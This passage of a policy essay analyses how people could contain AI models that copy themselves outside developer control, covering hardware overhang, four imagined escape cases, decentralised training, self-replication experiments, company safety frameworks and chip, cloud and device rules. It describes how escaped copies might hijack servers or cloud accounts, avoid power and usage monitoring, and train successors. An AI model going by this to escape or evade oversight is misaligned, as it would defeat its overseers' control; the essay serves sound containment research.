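The third row shows that defenders would have to halve the reachable share every year to keep their position from worsening. That would be demanding, but of the three quantities in the formula, the share is the one they can influence most directly, by checking customers' identities, patching servers and watching for unexplained use. It is also the one researchers know least about.

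These figures are upper limits that copies would take time to reach. A population that doubles every five days needs only 15 more days to fill a pool eight times as large. The size of the pool therefore makes little difference early in an outbreak, except that suitable machines are easier to find in a larger pool. It matters more if defenders fail to stop the outbreak early. The count in H100-equivalents is also rough because it measures speed but not memory.

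The formula gives the same result for a world with no limit. The stock of chips would be at least as large in that world, so a training-only limit does not create the additional chips. An escape after three years of a limit would be worse than an escape of the same model today, but probably not as bad as the escape of a much more capable model after three years without a limit.

### The hardware overhang debate

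Since well before the recent experiments, researchers have debated whether chips that accumulate during a pause would make it backfire. The usual term is "hardware overhang", which people use for two situations. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as having enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time somebody develops the software. Once one such system exists, there could quickly be a great many, which is the situation an escaped model would exploit.

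Arguments about pauses usually concern training instead. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as a situation in which leading companies could quickly make their systems more capable once allowed to, especially by training with more computing power. When the pause ended, companies would use the chips they had accumulated for much larger training runs, and several years of progress might happen at once.

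#### The case that a pause makes things worse

The most detailed recent version of this worry is Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) attributes the worry to Tom Davidson. Plan A would hold back software progress from about 2030 while the world kept building chips. According to the essay, total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

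The danger is that the agreement breaks down and companies use AI systems to improve AI. Davidson uses an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much computing power would make the resulting progress about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase in computing power by 2033 would therefore make progress 25 times as fast, and a ten-thousandfold increase by 2040 would make it about 600 times as fast. A transition that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033, or as little as a day in 2040. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start one.

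How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI development would be without the agreement. Davidson accepts that someone who already thinks extinction is 99% likely has little to lose from a faster transition. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, perhaps because they think a chip shortage would have kept progress slow, the accumulated chips could make things much worse.

A pause could also become harder to maintain as it went on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause together while their computing power doubles every six months. At the start, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. After two years it would need fewer than six, because it would have 16 times as many chips for the same task.

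The other country therefore has less and less time to discover the cheating and respond, so it has to pay for closer monitoring. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth its cost to both sides after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. All the inputs are illustrative assumptions, so the exact number of months matters less than how the shrinking response time raises monitoring costs.

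Some people who favour caution share the concern. Toby Ord, who thinks humanity has not established the safety or legitimacy needed to create superintelligence, accepts in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that a moratorium could backfire by letting computing power accumulate. A moratorium might also leave many developers just below the threshold, ready to race when it ends. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

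#### The case that a pause buys time

The historical record offers little support for this worry. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a case in which outside events halted a technology, its main input kept improving, and progress then caught up. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the war and did not properly resume until 1963, when drivers began using jet engines developed for aircraft. The record then rose very quickly for two years but did not quite return to the earlier trend.

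AI Impacts offers several explanations for the lack of examples. Governments rarely lift bans completely, and they tend to extend temporary ones or replace them with permanent rules. Investors and skilled workers leave a field that might be banned again. Progress in the input may also slow, because in the case of AI, chipmakers would lose some of their most important customers. AI Impacts concludes that overhang is plausible but should not be the default expectation.

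*Against argument from overhang risk* makes a similar point about demand for chips and argues that a pause still buys time. One commenter replied that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power after a three-year pause. The commenter also expected a real pause to cap only the largest training runs, leaving hobbyists and companies free to make existing models more efficient.

The commenter's second point seems right for a training-only limit. A complete ban on AI might well ruin the market for AI chips, but this limit would still let customers run models, and demand for that already exceeds what the chips can supply. Chipmakers would lose orders for training clusters but could sell much of the same hardware for inference, so the argument from lost demand is weakest against this kind of policy.

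The argument that bans tend to last is also less reassuring about an escape than about companies legally resuming the race. A lasting ban stops companies from openly using the accumulated chips, but an escaped model can start using some of them the day it gets out.

More chips can also support safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a developer whose computing power quadruples during a one-year delay. The developer can then repeat its original research schedule with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use some of the rest for safety research. In one scenario, building up safety knowledge before resuming development cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project. The delay would achieve little if safety research provides little protection, and nobody has measured how much a month of it provides.

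The same paper distinguishes the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of keeping existing models in use, which includes the possibility that one escapes. A pause in training removes the first danger while it lasts, but the second continues. If security does not improve during the pause, existing models have more time to escape, and more chips are available to them each year.

#### Holding back chips or software

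The disagreement has narrowed somewhat. *Five counterintuitive insights*, by a co-author of Plan A, concedes that accumulated chips could make a failed slowdown more dangerous than no slowdown. It still argues that even a simple slowdown is probably better than nothing, though "not robustly good". The author's personal guesses put the chance of a great future at 20% with no slowdown, 50% with a crude one lasting ten years and 95% with a well-run Plan A. Another co-author of the plan estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years.

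Plan A would address this by making the chips easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada, within reach of the United States. If the agreement collapsed, each side could destroy the other's data centres. Davidson doubts that either government would do so, because the economic damage would be immediate and enormous. He also points out that a country breaking the agreement could copy its model's weights elsewhere before its data centres were destroyed.

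He leans towards the opposite policy, at least to begin with, of halting chip production and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but would find it very hard to give up chips they had already built. The Plan A co-author objects that secret projects can copy algorithms far more easily than they can obtain chips.

Building more chips increases the supply that copies of an escaped model could use. Improving software can reduce the number of chips each copy needs, and it makes capable models small enough to run on machines that nobody monitors.

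## Four cases in which the hardware gap decides containment

Whether people could contain an escaped model depends a great deal on the hardware each copy needs. The four escapes below differ in those needs. They are imaginary, although real models come close to some of them. Each case covers what hardware a copy must have, who could cut it off, and what difference a limit on training would make.

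### A large model that needs data-centre servers

Suppose copies of the hypothetical trillion-parameter model are running outside their developer's control. Each copy needs at least seven H100s, which in practice means a whole eight-chip server.

A server like that is hard to hide in a house because it uses so much electricity. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households. Eight would draw about 13 kilowatts. Sacramento's electricity company has given police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts.

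Power readings are less useful for finding a copy that has taken over a server in a data centre, where a large, steady load is normal. But the server's owner can switch it off, so defenders would mostly need help from cloud providers and AI companies rather than millions of households. Copies would be most likely to last on servers whose owners don't look for them or won't cooperate.

A limit on training would leave all these copies running, but it could delay a smaller model with the same abilities, because someone would have to train that model.

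Home computers can do some of the work of servers by running a large model together. BigScience's *Petals*, a public volunteer project, splits large models among home computers, each of which holds one part. It generates up to 6 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model and up to 4 with a 180-billion-parameter one. A compressed trillion-parameter model would need about 20 top gaming cards. If each card were in a different person's computer and one owner switched theirs off, the model would stop until another machine took over the missing part.

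### A small, capable model that runs at home

Suppose the escaped model has about 30 billion parameters, fits on one gaming graphics card and can find new machines by itself. Nobody can switch off every copy, because each owner controls only one. Manufacturers and internet providers can slow the spread by fixing security flaws and blocking traffic, but defenders may have to settle for keeping the number of copies low.

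Copies that run on consumer hardware are either weak or slow. A model that fits on a gaming card trails the best models by months, and one spread across television boxes takes seconds to generate a single token. Containing such a system mostly means limiting what the copies can do to better-defended targets.

A limit on large training runs could affect even a model this small. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers often train them on far more text than would minimize the cost of training, as Rahman notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026).

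The Qwen3 models, for example, were trained on about 36 trillion tokens. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on that much text, with every parameter active for every token, takes 6 × 27 billion × 36 trillion, or about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is twice the training compute of the hypothetical trillion-parameter model, which has only 32 billion active parameters and was trained on less text. It is also nearly six times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training, but below the European and Californian thresholds.

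So a low limit would hold back many, but not all, small models along with the large ones. A model with 4 billion active parameters, like the one Anthropic ran on television boxes, could train on the same 36 trillion tokens using about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the threshold for MIRI's ban. No limit on training can remove the small models that people have already downloaded.

### A model that is dangerous only with heavy inference

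Some abilities might appear only when a model uses an enormous amount of computing power on one problem. Suppose a model fits on a server with eight H100s, but produces a dangerous result only after its developer runs it on 1,000 H100s for a week. An escaped copy running on eight H100s would need 875 days, or about two years and five months, to do the same computation.

This copy has lost most of its dangerous ability. To recover it, the copy would have to rent 1,000 chips, at about $504,000 a week if each costs $3 an hour, or take over that many. The owners of those chips could then remove the ability without finding every copy, perhaps by closing one large account. The copy could still survive on its original server and try again.

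Whether the need for heavy inference would contain a model depends largely on how its work can be divided. The most demanding answer in the earlier estimates of inference scaling was 160 million tokens long, which takes 37 days to write in one sequence. If the model could split the work into many parallel attempts, one eight-chip server could write all 160 million tokens in between two hours and five days, depending on the length of the texts. For an answer of that size, a single server would be enough, so the need for heavy inference would do very little to contain the model.

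Slow machines, by contrast, are limited by work that must be done in sequence. The two million television boxes in Anthropic's calculation could together write 160 million tokens in under an hour if the work divided perfectly. But each group of boxes writes only 0.39 tokens a second, so if 1% of those tokens had to be written in sequence, that part alone would take 47 days.

A training-only limit might make models of this kind more common, because developers who could not train larger models would look for gains in longer reasoning. The limit could still help with containment by making it harder to train a model that has the same ability without long reasoning.

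### Escaped copies that train a successor

In the last case, the escaped copies try to train a model more capable than themselves. The law would not stop them, but they would still need chips, data and time. Downloading a better model would be easier for as long as developers keep publishing them. Training a successor makes most sense for the copies if a limit on training runs has cut off the supply of new models.

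In August 2026, the open research project Marin began a conventional training run for a 535-billion-parameter model. According to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026), the model has 23 billion active parameters, and training takes about three months on 18 trillion tokens of text. The Chinese technology site Huxiu reports in *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) that the run uses 11 racks of 72 linked chips, or about 1,800 H100-equivalents by Rahman's figures for racks of this type.

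#### Training over ordinary internet connections

Escaped copies would probably have to gather chips in many places. In March 2025, Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reported researcher Ege Erdil's view that training a frontier model across ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Developers still can't train a frontier model this way, but they have since trained much larger models over the internet than they had by then.

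*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from communities that pool machines over the internet with no central control. Google DeepMind, using the company approach, trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions and matched the quality of training at a single site, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Escaped copies would be closer to the community approach, except that the machines' owners would not have agreed to take part.

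*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest completed community training run. Up to 20 sites took part at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. The sites trained separately for 20 minutes, spent about 70 seconds exchanging compressed updates, then repeated the cycle. They spent 94.5% of the time computing, so slow connections were hardly a constraint. The finished model performed about as well as Meta's Llama-2-70B, from 2023.

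The table compares runs over the internet with conventional ones:

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 sites with 112 H100s |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 sites, mostly with eight B200s each |
| Orion-100B, stopped early | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 48 single A100s in five data centres |
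| Marin, as planned | 535 billion, 23 billion active | 18 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 | 11 racks of 72 linked chips |
| Grok 4 | Not published | Not published | 5 × 10^26 | Data centre |

Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth as much computation, which is about half of what MIRI's draft would allow.

In the Orion-100B test, the company Macrocosmos split the model itself between machines, so no site had to hold all of it. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that training ran at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. The company stopped the run after two days to save money. At its average of 9,000 tokens a second, the run would have needed almost four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B did. The test showed that the arrangement works, but it did not produce a useful model.

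Contributors can also train a model without regularly exchanging updates. *Teutonic-I 10B*, by dendriteholdings, describes a 70-day competition in mid-2026 in which contributors separately trained the current best version of a model. A new version replaced it if it predicted text measurably better. The best of the 203 winning versions had 8.6 billion parameters and averaged 62% on 11 benchmarks, compared with 58% for Covenant-72B. Training in turns like this needs no links between sites, but each contributor needs enough hardware to train the whole model.

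#### The penalty for spreading out

When sites train separately for a while, their versions of the model drift apart, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Epoch AI estimates that using eight sites instead of one has the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. Extending the trend to 10,000 sites suggests the project would need six times as much computation as a data centre to reach the same performance.

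Rahman, who works at MIRI, simulated a rich developer trying to evade a training limit. Over connections of 100 megabits a second, a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about three times as much as in a data centre. A 10^26 FLOP run would need $3.8 billion of hardware, more than 2,000 times as much as a 10^24 FLOP run. The simulation extrapolates from small experiments to as many as 250 times the number of sites, so its larger figures are very uncertain.

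Rahman concludes that training spread across many sites could exceed every existing or proposed threshold. Epoch AI agrees that frontier-scale training over the internet is probably technically feasible, but doubts that such projects will gather enough chips this decade. Training runs over the internet have grown about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At its peak, Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power for a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, but that power came from volunteers who had chosen to take part.

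#### How much training escaped copies could afford

The answer depends mostly on how many chips the copies reach. Assuming that the chips achieve 35% of peak speed and work together as well as in a data centre, 90 days of training would give:

| Chips reached | Training in 90 days | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 40 H100s | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | Less than a quarter of Covenant-72B |
| 1,000 H100s | 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP | About the same as Marin |
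| 15,000 H100s | 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP | About a twelfth of Grok 4 |

By the highest estimate, two million television boxes equal forty H100s, though they could not actually do this kind of training. The figure of 15,000 assumes, as before, that a model might reach 0.1% of the world's AI chips. Even after a sixfold penalty for scattered sites, that many chips could do more than twice the training of the hypothetical trillion-parameter model. Scattered hardware therefore would not rule out a successor if the population had grown that large. But the chips could not run existing copies while training a successor, so the population would have to give up most of its other activities for months.

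An escaped AI would also have to keep its machines. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Google's researchers simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year. Dividing the chips into 16 groups that did not wait for one another raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40% to 86%. One failure per chip per year means that about 0.3% of the chips fail each day. Defenders who removed 10% a day would take chips away more than 30 times as fast, and unlike the simulated failures, these losses might be permanent.

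Training sites that copies of the AI or their accomplices set up from scratch would show up in electricity use. Parshall reports that cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, from an estimated 4,000 sites at the peak. Each site drew roughly as much power as 16 H100s. The electricity company compared readings across its network to estimate where the power was going, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. This is encouraging evidence that utilities can find thousands of small sites, although this method would not find hijacked chips in a data centre.

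Larger projects would be easier to detect. A run of 10^27 FLOP over two years would need about 20,000 H100s. Parshall estimates that they would draw 32 megawatts at a single site, and satellites can readily detect facilities above about 10 megawatts.

#### A limit gives slow training more time

A strict limit could make slow, secret training more worthwhile. A developer should not spend so long on a run that somebody could start later, with better chips and methods, and finish with a better model. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth starting, in which each growth rate enters as a natural logarithm:

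longest useful run = 1 ÷ (growth in chips per dollar + growth in training efficiency + growth in spending)

Computing power per dollar now grows 1.37-fold a year, training efficiency threefold and spending on the largest runs 3.5-fold. The formula gives 1 ÷ (ln 1.37 + ln 3 + ln 3.5), or about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that under a treaty like MIRI's, these would grow by 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which gives about two years. An escaped population with a fixed number of chips could then do more than five times as much training before newer models made it pointless. Investigators would also have more than five times as long to find the population.

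#### Teaching a child from scratch

Copies might try to pass on what they have learned by training a new model. Arend Hintze tested this in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026), with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the parent. The child had the same design but started with random weights, and it learned to match the parent's predictions using text the parent had generated.

Teaching with 2 billion tokens took two days on an H200, a data-centre chip, or three on a gaming card. On seven benchmarks, the child then beat random guessing by about a third as much as its parent did. The loss was greater where the parent's predictions were uncertain than where they were confident. Teaching a child with 10 billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days, so producing 100 of them on one gaming card would take about four and a half years. Projections suggest that the child would still perform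 worse than its parent even after 100 billion tokens, although the data are also compatible with steadier improvement.

Hintze concludes that for a large model, reproducing by teaching "remains, for now, technically and economically infeasible". The experiment used one small parent, one generation and little hardware, and a population with thousands of chips could do far more teaching. But more chips would not remove the main problem, which is that a successor needs to be better than its parent, and a child that learns only from its parent's text has no obvious way to become better.

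Random changes to the weights did not help much either. In another experiment, Hintze let 400 populations of tiny models, each with about 11,000 weights, copy themselves with small mutations for up to 5,000 generations. Their average score on a simple game rose from 50% to between 57% and 60%, then stalled. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out, and 12 others acquired a change that switched mutation off. These models are too small to show what a large one would do, but the result weakens the argument that escaped copies would soon evolve greater abilities through copying errors.

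#### Fine-tuning is much cheaper

An escaped model can copy its weights exactly and then train the copy a little further, rather than starting from scratch. Hintze identifies this as the main remaining possibility but did not test it.

The hardware barrier is far lower for fine-tuning. Lidin and colleagues fine-tuned Covenant-72B on 14.8 billion tokens, just over 1% of the number used in pre-training. That takes about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in about two weeks at 35% of peak speed. This total is also below the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's inspectors would begin to monitor a run. Neither the need for chips nor a training limit would reliably prevent fine-tuning on this scale.

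Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves or teach it a narrow skill, but a short run is unlikely to make it much more capable. Large gains in reasoning have come from reinforcement learning, which can take far more computing power, though scattered machines can do part of the work. The need for linked chips is therefore a strong barrier to pre-training a large successor, a weaker one to improving an existing model by reinforcement learning, and hardly any barrier to small adjustments.

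### What would move a model from one case to another

The case a real model falls into changes over time. GLM-5.2, for example, currently needs a server to run at a useful speed, but if a small model matched it on long tasks, those abilities would be available on home computers.

| Case | Hardware needed | Who could cut it off | Effect of a training limit | What would change the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
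| Large model on servers | About eight H100s per copy | Cloud providers and other server owners | Copies keep running, but smaller models with the same abilities may arrive later | It becomes a home model if a version that fits on a gaming card can do the same long tasks |
| Small model at home | One gaming card, or a group of cheaper devices | Each owner, one machine at a time | None on published models; a low limit can hold back better ones | It becomes a server model if the tasks that matter turn out to need more memory or speed than homes have |
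| Model that needs heavy inference | One server to survive, perhaps 1,000 chips to be dangerous | Owners of the extra chips, who can remove the ability but not every copy | None on inference, but it may block training that would make the ability cheaper | It becomes a server or home model if inference gets much cheaper or the work splits into independent parts |
| Copies training a successor | Roughly 1,000 linked H100s for months, or a few chips for fine-tuning | Chip owners, with help from inspectors and electricity companies | Monitoring may expose the run, but slow training stays worthwhile for longer | Any of the other models could reach this case by gathering enough chips, or sooner if training works well on scattered, unreliable machines |

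## Rules that would cover the machines that run models

A limit on training would not stop escaped copies of a model from running, so some proposals add rules for finished weights and for the machines that could run them. Weight security is meant to prevent an escape, while rules on chips, cloud accounts and household devices are meant to limit where an escaped copy can run.

### Keeping the weights inside

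A closed model has to copy its weights off the developer's machines before it can run anywhere else. In October 2024, Anthropic published controls it planned to use to protect its weights. Employees would get only temporary access, and only after giving a reason, confirming the request with a hardware device and getting a colleague's approval. The company also planned to plant fake weights that would set off an alarm if an intruder accessed them.

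Most of these controls would hinder a model as much as they would a human thief. But a model that works as a programmer inside the company starts with access that an outside thief lacks. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its main security standard had to stop, and a capable model working inside the company resembles one.

RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt roughly the fourth level for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, but Anthropic does not promise to do so alone. The fifth level is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations, and RAND calls it "currently not possible".

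Few people object to weight security in principle, but it slows research, and a company that accepts the delay may fall behind competitors that don't. International inspection could also create new places to steal weights from. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the inspectorate could ask for copies of any model whose training it monitored, including the finished version, so it would need security as good as the developer's.

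### Replication in the companies' own frameworks

Companies decide how much protection a model needs partly by testing what it can do. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic has twice reduced how much replication counts in these decisions and that OpenAI has done so once, and the companies' documents confirm this.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, for a model with "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability", as quoted by a commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this trigger into a checkpoint with weaker consequences. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* complained that the company had not explained why. Anthropic did say that it had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test because the new ones better assessed its existing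 benchmark, tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, but this doesn't explain why it weakened the consequences of the result.

The February 2026 rewrite changed much more than the treatment of replication. Anthropic had previously committed to a set of safeguards for each level of ability. It now sets out what a developer should be able to argue about a model's safety, and separates its own plans from its advice to the industry. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research, and one for misaligned AI systems with access to sensitive assets. None is about replication. The last is about sabotage, but it overlaps with replication because it covers models capable of acting deceptively inside an AI company.

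Anthropic (2026) gave three general reasons for the rewrite: it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to provide the strongest protections alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports a further justification, that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force an expensive response or even a pause.

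None of these reasons is specific to replication, and the first applies less to replication than to biological weapons. Anthropic's example of an ambiguous result is a laboratory trial so slow that stronger models arrived before it ended. A researcher can find out within hours whether a copied model answers requests, but judging whether the copy would survive outside a test is much harder.

OpenAI's original framework barred the company from releasing a model that still scored above "medium" in any tracked category after safeguards were applied. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* classes autonomous replication as a research category, meaning that it could cause severe harm but does not yet meet the criteria for tracking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a tracked danger has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new,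 and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said it was still working on threat models and tests for the research categories. Outside researchers have since measured replication from start to finish, which weakens the objection that it can't be measured well enough to track, but whether the harm would be severe is still in dispute.

The demotions have probably made little difference to security so far. Anthropic has applied its Level 3 safeguards to relevant models since May 2025, mainly because of biological and chemical weapons. It also plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a model that nobody can reliably shut down as a loss of control, which would cover an escaped copy. But neither company now has a threshold at which a greater ability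 to replicate would by itself require stronger protection.

### Restricting the release of weights

Security can't protect weights that a developer has already published. A restriction on open releases could require developers to test each model first and withhold its weights if, for example, the model could copy itself between machines without help. This would close off the easiest way to obtain a capable model. Anthropic also recommends that developers across the industry show, for models that help with weapons, that theft of the weights would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. This is hard to show for weights that anyone can download.

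Restricting open-weight models would mainly hurt researchers and small companies. Nearly all public tests of the whole replication process, for example, relied on such models. Developers could give approved researchers access to closed weights instead, but they would then choose who checks their work. The US government has also resisted restrictions. Its National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised officials in 2024 to monitor open models rather than restrict them, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages their release.

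A restriction in one country would achieve little. For example, an American rule would not have kept GLM-5.2 off the internet, because it comes from a Chinese company. Open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, so a rule would also have to take effect quickly to cover open models that match today's closed ones.

Scher and colleagues' draft would also restrict research on general methods that make training much cheaper, methods for training on scattered machines, and designs for more efficient AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching anything in the prohibited category. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted.

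Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They argue that without the research ban, better methods would eventually let people train dangerous models on ordinary computers, which they do not think governments should monitor. The ban would also help with containment by slowing the improvement of small models that run on home machines. But the knowledge is already widespread. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that at least several million people have basic technical knowledge of AI. One precedent they cite is the American export rules that classed cryptography as a defence article until 1996. Those rules show that such controls are possible, and also that they can hold back a technology with many ordinary uses.

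### Declaring chips and moving them to monitored sites

The draft treaty would put most of the world's AI chips under inspection. It would cover any group of chips with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together over a network. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify, as would a single rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips.

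Governments would have 120 days to find every such group on their territory and bring it into a declared facility. They would register the location, type and number of the chips and update the register every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the inspectorate's approval, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Any factory where they could not do this would have to stop making AI chips.

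Owners would keep their machines. A large data centre could stay where it was, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a bigger site and use it remotely. People could also keep using existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using those with public weights.

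The inspectors would mainly be looking for training runs, so a copy that was only running might not interest them. Other provisions would help more against an escape. The inspectorate could make operators declare what their chips were doing and rerun some of the declared work to check. An escaped copy would then show up as computation that matched no declaration. The draft also allows for mechanisms to switch chips off remotely, which would help defenders remove copies from many servers at once.

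Copies on smaller groups of chips would escape these rules. One server with eight H100s can hold the compressed trillion-parameter model and is well below the limit. Scher and colleagues suggest the limit might have to drop to eight H100s, but the same server would still go unmonitored. The model's weights fill 500 gigabytes and six chips hold only 480, so the limit would have to drop to six chips to cover every group that could hold the model. Enforcing such a limit would be very hard. Scher and colleagues think authorities could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100.

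Critics object that too many chips have already been sold to track them all down, and that new production will soon dwarf the old stock anyway. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. They would look for chips using sales records, electricity readings and interviews with data-centre technicians, and would involve the police where they suspected smuggling. Even a partial search has some value for containing an escape, because it reduces the number of servers where a copy could stay unnoticed.

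The rules would also affect computing unrelated to advanced AI. Forty-one gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each have more memory than 16 H100s, so a film studio or a university laboratory might have to declare its machines. Military and intelligence agencies own large clusters and would not want foreign inspectors to enter them. The draft would allow less intrusive checks there, though Scher and colleagues concede that other countries might find this unfair. Permanent inspection of private businesses has precedents, such as the two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant in the United States.

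### Chips that can run models but not train them together

Governments could make inspection easier by restricting chips so that they can still run models but are nearly useless for large training runs. A data centre with slow cables between its servers could still answer customers' requests but would struggle to train a large model. The draft treaty would let inspectors cap the speed of these links, as well as the chips' arithmetic speed, memory speed or numerical precision.

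Inspectors would have to check the cables in person at first. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop controls built into the chips that could withstand covert tampering by a state. They think engineers could then add these controls to existing chips within another one to two years, if the authorities already knew where the chips were.

These restrictions do almost nothing to stop an escaped model from running, because a copy needs only chips that can run models. They would hinder copies that tried to train a successor, but less than they once would have, because Covenant-72B was trained across sites linked by slow connections and reinforcement learning consists largely of inference. The permitted link speed also cannot be too low, since the seven or more chips that share a frontier model have to exchange data for every token.

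The duty to declare chips would be a stronger obstacle to training runs like Covenant-72B. Each site had at least eight B200s, equal to about 18 H100s in arithmetic speed, so even one site would have exceeded the limit. Under the policy, owners of restricted chips could not use them for permitted training, such as medical models, unless inspectors lifted the caps.

### Identity checks at cloud providers

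A copy that cannot take over a server might rent one. Identity-check rules would require cloud providers to find out who their customers are before renting them chips. The models that AISI tested in 2025 failed such checks, but an escaped copy could take over an existing customer's account or pay somebody to open one.

Goemans and colleagues also discuss two ways providers could monitor customers after they sign up. The first is an automatic filter that examines what customers ask a model to do and keeps records only when it finds a specific sign of misuse. This is hardest to apply to customers who rent hardware and run their own model on it, as an escaped copy would. The second is to look for unusual patterns of computation without reading any content. But eight H100s at $3 an hour each cost about $17,000 a month, and a provider could easily mistake a copy running on them for a small company's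 chatbot. A model that needed 1,000 chips for a week would be easier to notice, though Goemans and colleagues are unsure that such heavy use will remain exceptional.

Privacy is the main objection. Goemans and colleagues cite the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, which argues that identity checks are incompatible with other rules, such as those on privacy. They also doubt that providers could monitor content on the necessary scale legally and at a profit. As a compromise, they suggest inspecting detailed records only when a content warning coincides with a jump in computing, and leaving verified customers alone if the activity fits their legitimate business. This would protect most customers' privacy, but an AI copy that worked quietly would probably go unnoticed too.

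Identity checks would still make it easier to close the accounts of many copies at once, because the false customers may share payment details or a guarantor. Email addresses alone would reveal much less about which accounts are connected.

### Basic security for home devices

If a small model were spreading across televisions and routers, the main problem would be the devices' weak security, and chip inspections and cloud accounts would be irrelevant. The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has applied to most internet-connected consumer devices since April 2024. It bans default passwords that are the same on every unit or easy to guess. Manufacturers must also tell people how to report security flaws and state how long they will supply updates.

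The law makes devices harder to take over, but only in limited ways. A manufacturer can state a short update period. A password rule also doesn't protect against a manufacturer that builds a backdoor into its own product, as the maker of the XCPE television boxes did. Regulators would have to keep such products off the market, but many people buy them cheaply from foreign sellers online.

The law's greatest weakness is that it does not cover devices people already own. If owners replaced a tenth of the remaining old devices each year, replacing half of them would take more than six years. Anthropic's researchers thought small models might be able to replicate on such devices within months. Internet providers could act faster by blocking suspicious traffic or warning customers whose devices were infected, but this raises the same privacy objection as cloud monitoring.

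Security rules for devices add to manufacturers' costs and may raise the price of the cheapest products. But they are among the easiest of these measures to justify. Criminals already use millions of badly protected devices, so the rules would be useful even if no AI ever escaped.

### Uncooperative states and concentrated power

A government might sign an agreement on chips and then cheat. Under the draft treaty, inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. Member states would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and the United States and China would each run their own checks.

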